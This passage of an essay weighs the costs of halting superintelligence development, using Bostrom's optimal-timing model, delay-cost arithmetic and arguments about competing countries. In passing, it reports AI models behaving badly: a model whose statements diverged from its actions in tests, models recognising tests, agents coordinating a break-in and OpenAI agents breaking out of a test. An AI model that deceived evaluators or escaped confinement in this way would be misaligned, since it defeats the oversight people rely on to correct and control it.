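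Supporters also have a reason not to wait for clearer evidence of danger, since governments might by then be unable to enforce a halt. Miotti argues that governments could enforce a prohibition today because the supply chain is so narrow. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands builds the machines for making them, and satellites can spot the largest data centers. As chips and methods improve, building a superintelligence may take so little equipment that nobody could monitor it, possibly within a few years.

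## What a lasting halt would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If a superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths, people would die because a safety standard that nobody could meet had halted its development. Goertzel made this point in 2010 with his remark about his grandma, and others have since quantified it.

### Deaths during the wait

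Yampolskiy and Hunt have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom was among the first to warn that AI could end humanity, and the paper shocked some readers who knew his earlier work.

His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence cured aging, people might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

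(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom has since explained that he was calculating when life expectancy goes up, not calling a 97% risk acceptable. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

If nobody can ever meet a safety standard, the right comparison is between launching AI now and never launching it. If somebody might meet the standard in ten years, the decision should depend on how much safer the delay would make the launch. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point.

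Simple arithmetic supports both judgments, at least for people now alive. With about 8.2 billion of them, one point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. A year's ordinary deaths come to about 0.75% of the population. So if AI could prevent all of those, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by about three quarters of a point to save lives overall. (Barnett says that nearly a billion people would die in a decade of delay, which looks high, since ten years at the current rate is 620 million.)

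People who want to halt only superintelligence reply that weaker AI can find many of the cures. Barnett doubts that specialized medical AI would be enough. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He expects general-purpose AI workers to matter much more, and thinks nobody can remove their danger without making them less useful. This is a good argument against halting all general AI, but a weaker one against Aguirre's proposal, which would leave today's general systems running under regulation.

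Progress in medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live to see it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. That seems fair, because so much of his case depends on the daily death toll.

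Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and healthy can more easily wait. He adds that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may find its own reasons to put off the launch, and the halt may never end.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everybody, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for himself. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's people to agree first. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would be a blanket prohibition, which he finds "a bit much". He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, life expectancy is a poor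 guide to what people want. But the objection about consent also applies to a delay, since nobody has asked the dying whether they accept it.

### Other dangers

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might help governments avoid wars and counter engineered viruses. During a halt, people would face those dangers without it.

They would also still face the dangers of existing AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties are still unknown, from the danger of having the current one. A pause stops the first but prolongs the second, so if today's models already help people make weapons, stopping at today's level means living with that for longer.

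In the earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-time danger of launching a superintelligence against the steady danger of other catastrophes while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", though any such estimate is very speculative.

The cost of a lasting halt depends largely on how large the dangers other than AI are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. That leaves less than 0.1% a year for everything else, and superintelligence would remove only part of it. Such a small yearly risk is a weak reason to hurry by a year or two, but over a century it could add up to several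 percent.

### Who builds it instead

If one country halts its AI companies, companies elsewhere can continue. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state would take the lead, and Bostrom adds that the work could move underground or to less scrupulous developers. Bostrom also says that if the halt exempted national security, armed forces might take over the research, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.

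A paper by the economist Gan shows how little time a country might have. Most of its numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, so they describe a scenario and are not measurements. In that scenario, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader has about 30 months in total.

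If the leading country also caps the chance of catastrophe at about 5% a month across its three frontier companies, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months altogether, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep to the cap and stay ahead of the rival. And 5% a month is an extremely loose cap. A country that insisted on one in a million would have to reach an agreement with its rival or let the rival go first.

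Supporters of a halt can answer that a rival who loses control of a superintelligence doesn't win anything. If nearly every developer would lose control, racing makes no sense for any of them. The competition argument is strongest if superintelligence is safe enough that a careless developer has a fair chance of controlling it, but dangerous enough that a careful one needs more time.

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He argues that people now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but closer to the threshold they will only have to look at what existing systems do. The summary adds that agreement might also get harder. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly, a lab with a small head start could soon be many years ahead, so each side would have more to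 gain by going first.

Bostrom worries that a tightly enforced worldwide agreement to halt AI development could become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere, and that the enforcers might acquire totalitarian powers. If enforcement were loose, the least cooperative states would carry on. He is more comfortable with a leading company pausing to use its lead for extra precautions, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up.

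Bostrom also considers a rule that permits AGI only once it meets safety standards. He thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but that in practice officials would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. One supporter of a pause replied that many of the problems Bostrom lists are problems with a pause that fails. That is true, but anyone who proposes a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen if it did.

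### When the halt ends

Barnett feared that lawmakers would keep extending a halt to avoid a sudden jump in capability at the end. Others worry about the jump itself. In 2023, opponents of a pause pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a halt, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

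Better methods would add to this. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition halved about every nine months. Ten years at that rate would give another factor of about 10,000. Progress would probably be slower under a halt, since researchers couldn't try out their ideas on large models, but even a small part of that gain would make the jump much bigger.

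A sudden jump in capability is dangerous because people lose the chance to adjust. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, its failures are usually small enough to fix, and developers can use the older model to help check the newer one. After a long halt, the first new model could be far more capable than any that people have handled.

However, a halt produces no jump if it never ends, or if it ends in stages, with a limit on computing that rises slowly each year. The worst case is a halt that governments maintain for years and then abandon in a hurry before anybody has met the standard, perhaps because a rival is catching up. An unattainable standard makes this more likely because it gives governments no orderly way to end the halt.

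### What people learn only by building

Opponents of a pause in 2023 had a deeper objection, that halting development would stop much of the research that makes AI safer. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they watch it fail, change something and watch again. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have forced safety researchers to test every idea on a model that the opponents thought already behaved fairly well.

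The critics pointed to the years before 2020 as evidence. Safety researchers worked mostly on theory then because they had nothing resembling a general AI to study. By the critics' account, this work helped very little and some of it misled people. The institute that Goertzel attacked has conceded that its research program failed. This is decent evidence that theory alone is not enough, but weaker evidence about a pause in which researchers have powerful models to experiment on.

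Barnett extends the argument from research to ordinary use. He says planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because many people used them and engineers fixed the problems that came up. He thinks current models are improving in the same way, and in January 2026 he saw no empirical reason to think their good behavior was deceptive. The gap between Claude Mythos 5's statements and its actions in the British tests that July makes that view harder to accept, though it doesn't prove deliberate deception. Barnett's examples are also all technologies whose accidents killed only a small fraction of humanity.

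The main reply is that existing models leave plenty to study, which is a stronger reply now than it was in 2023. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how hundreds of agents would coordinate a break-in, or how often a later model would recognize a test. They needed stronger systems, as the critics had said. But those systems now exist, and nobody understands them well. Researchers could spend years studying why Mythos 5 attacked, even if nobody trained a stronger model.

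Gan's scenario partly supports this reply. A one-year pause at the start of the 18 months, with research chips switched to safety work, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A later start does noticeably better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early on stops applying. Even in that case, the least favorable to an early start, pausing at the best time, about nine months in, lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the beginning. But an early start in Gan's scenario still comes after AI can fully automate software engineering, so the result doesn't support having stopped at GPT-4. It also assumes that a year of safety work can greatly reduce the risk.

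Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the system they mean to launch. They could examine it in confinement, correct it, and use its abilities to speed up the work. In his model, the remaining risk at first falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. These rates are guesses. If they are roughly right, the best time for a pause is between building the system and launching it, and Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach requires the system to stay confined while people study it, but OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

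### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If civilization could spread through the galaxies and last for billions of years, raising the chance of that future by one percentage point would be worth at least 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. Losing the whole future would be far worse than starting it late, so safety matters far more than speed.

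In the 2026 paper, Bostrom favors delays of months or years because he counts only people who already exist, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. He hasn't found an error in his 2003 calculation, which mainly counted everyone who might ever live. Future people would lose nothing by being born ten million years later, but people alive today can't wait that long for a cure. The 2003 essay had already noted that a person-affecting view would give speed more weight.

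The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for the version of its model in which people value every future year of life equally.

| How much of the remaining risk each year removes | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
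| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, either because safety work lowers the risk quickly or because it lowers it too slowly to be worth waiting for. None of them would satisfy a regulator who wanted a very low risk. In a more cautious version, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people still launch when it is about 21%. If it falls by 90% a year, they launch at 1.3%.

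But Bostrom's method can also favor a permanent halt. If people discount future years by 3% a year, so that distant centuries count for little, and safety research makes no progress, they should never launch at a risk of 50% or more.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion thought that considering only existing people decided the answer in advance. They also pointed out that existing people care about what happens after they die, and that many want humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that this restricted view deserves some weight, but that he would not endorse it all things considered. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a politician who quotes the surgery comparison will probably leave out Bostrom's qualification.

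Barnett rejects the 2003 argument for another reason. He says an AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilization and spread through space, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth lifeless. On that view, the deaths would be a terrible loss to the people alive today but would not end the long future. His objection depends on the AI's civilization being worth having. Someone who thinks the AI would have no inner life, or would fill the galaxies with things nobody values, has no reason to accept its civilization as a substitute for a human one.

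### How long to wait

A small model shows how these disagreements affect the length of a halt. The numbers are only for illustration. Suppose that building a superintelligence today has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each year of waiting removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that each year's delay costs 0.5% of the value at stake, which is everything people would gain if it went well. After t years the risk is 10% × 0.8ᵗ, and another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it removes more than it costs:

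0.2 × 10% × 0.8ᵗ > 0.5%

This is true until the risk drops below 2.5%. The risk is 2.6% after six years and 2.1% after seven, so people should build after seven years.

If the law requires a risk of one in a million, reaching it takes 52 years. The extra 45 years of delay lose about 22 percentage points of the value at stake, and the lower risk saves about 2. If a year's delay loses only 0.05%, however, the best wait is 17 years, and the strict rule looks much less foolish. The table adds up the losses from delay and from risk, in percentage points.

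| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Total loss if a year costs 0.5% | Total loss if a year costs 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 2.1% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 0.2% | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| 52 | One in a million | 26 | 2.6 |

If delay is very harmful, the one-in-a-million rule does more harm than building immediately. If delay is only slightly harmful, the rule is too strict but still far better than building immediately. If delay is harmless, people should wait forever, because each year removes a little more risk.

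The 2003 essay implies that delay loses a very small part of the future. If the future lasts a billion years, each year's delay loses about a billionth of it. At that rate, the best wait in this model is 76 years, far less than ten million, because hardly any risk remains to remove by then. Other existential dangers shorten the wait much more. If they have a 0.05% chance each year of destroying the whole future, and superintelligence would remove them, even someone who cares mainly about future generations should build it after about 17 years.

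How much people now alive would lose from a halt depends on the death rate one assumes. With a 10% risk that falls by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of only about five weeks. That is largely because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because so many people are young. With that rate, the formula gives a wait of five years. His constant rate makes short delays look about three times as deadly as they are, although the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

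The starting risk matters less than people might expect. With the original delay cost, raising the risk from 10% to 50% lengthens the best wait from seven years to 14. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's 75% for a full-speed takeoff, one forecasting group's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Barnett thinks the risk is very low. If it is below 2.5%, building now is the best choice in the model.

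How fast waiting reduces the risk is harder to settle because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a year or two would be enough, and Barnett thinks delay would hardly lower the risk. If he is right, and the risk falls only when people build and use the systems, it stays at 10% however long they wait, and a halt gains nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build AGI, simply assumes that waiting makes success more likely, and the one-fifth in the example here rests on the same assumption.

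Rivals can also make a long delay impossible, because nobody can choose to wait seven years if another country will build a superintelligence in one, whatever the formula's result. Until people agree on these inputs, the model supports neither a long halt nor a short one. Someone who thinks delay does little harm and research is productive can use it to defend a very strict standard, and Barnett can use it to argue for building now.
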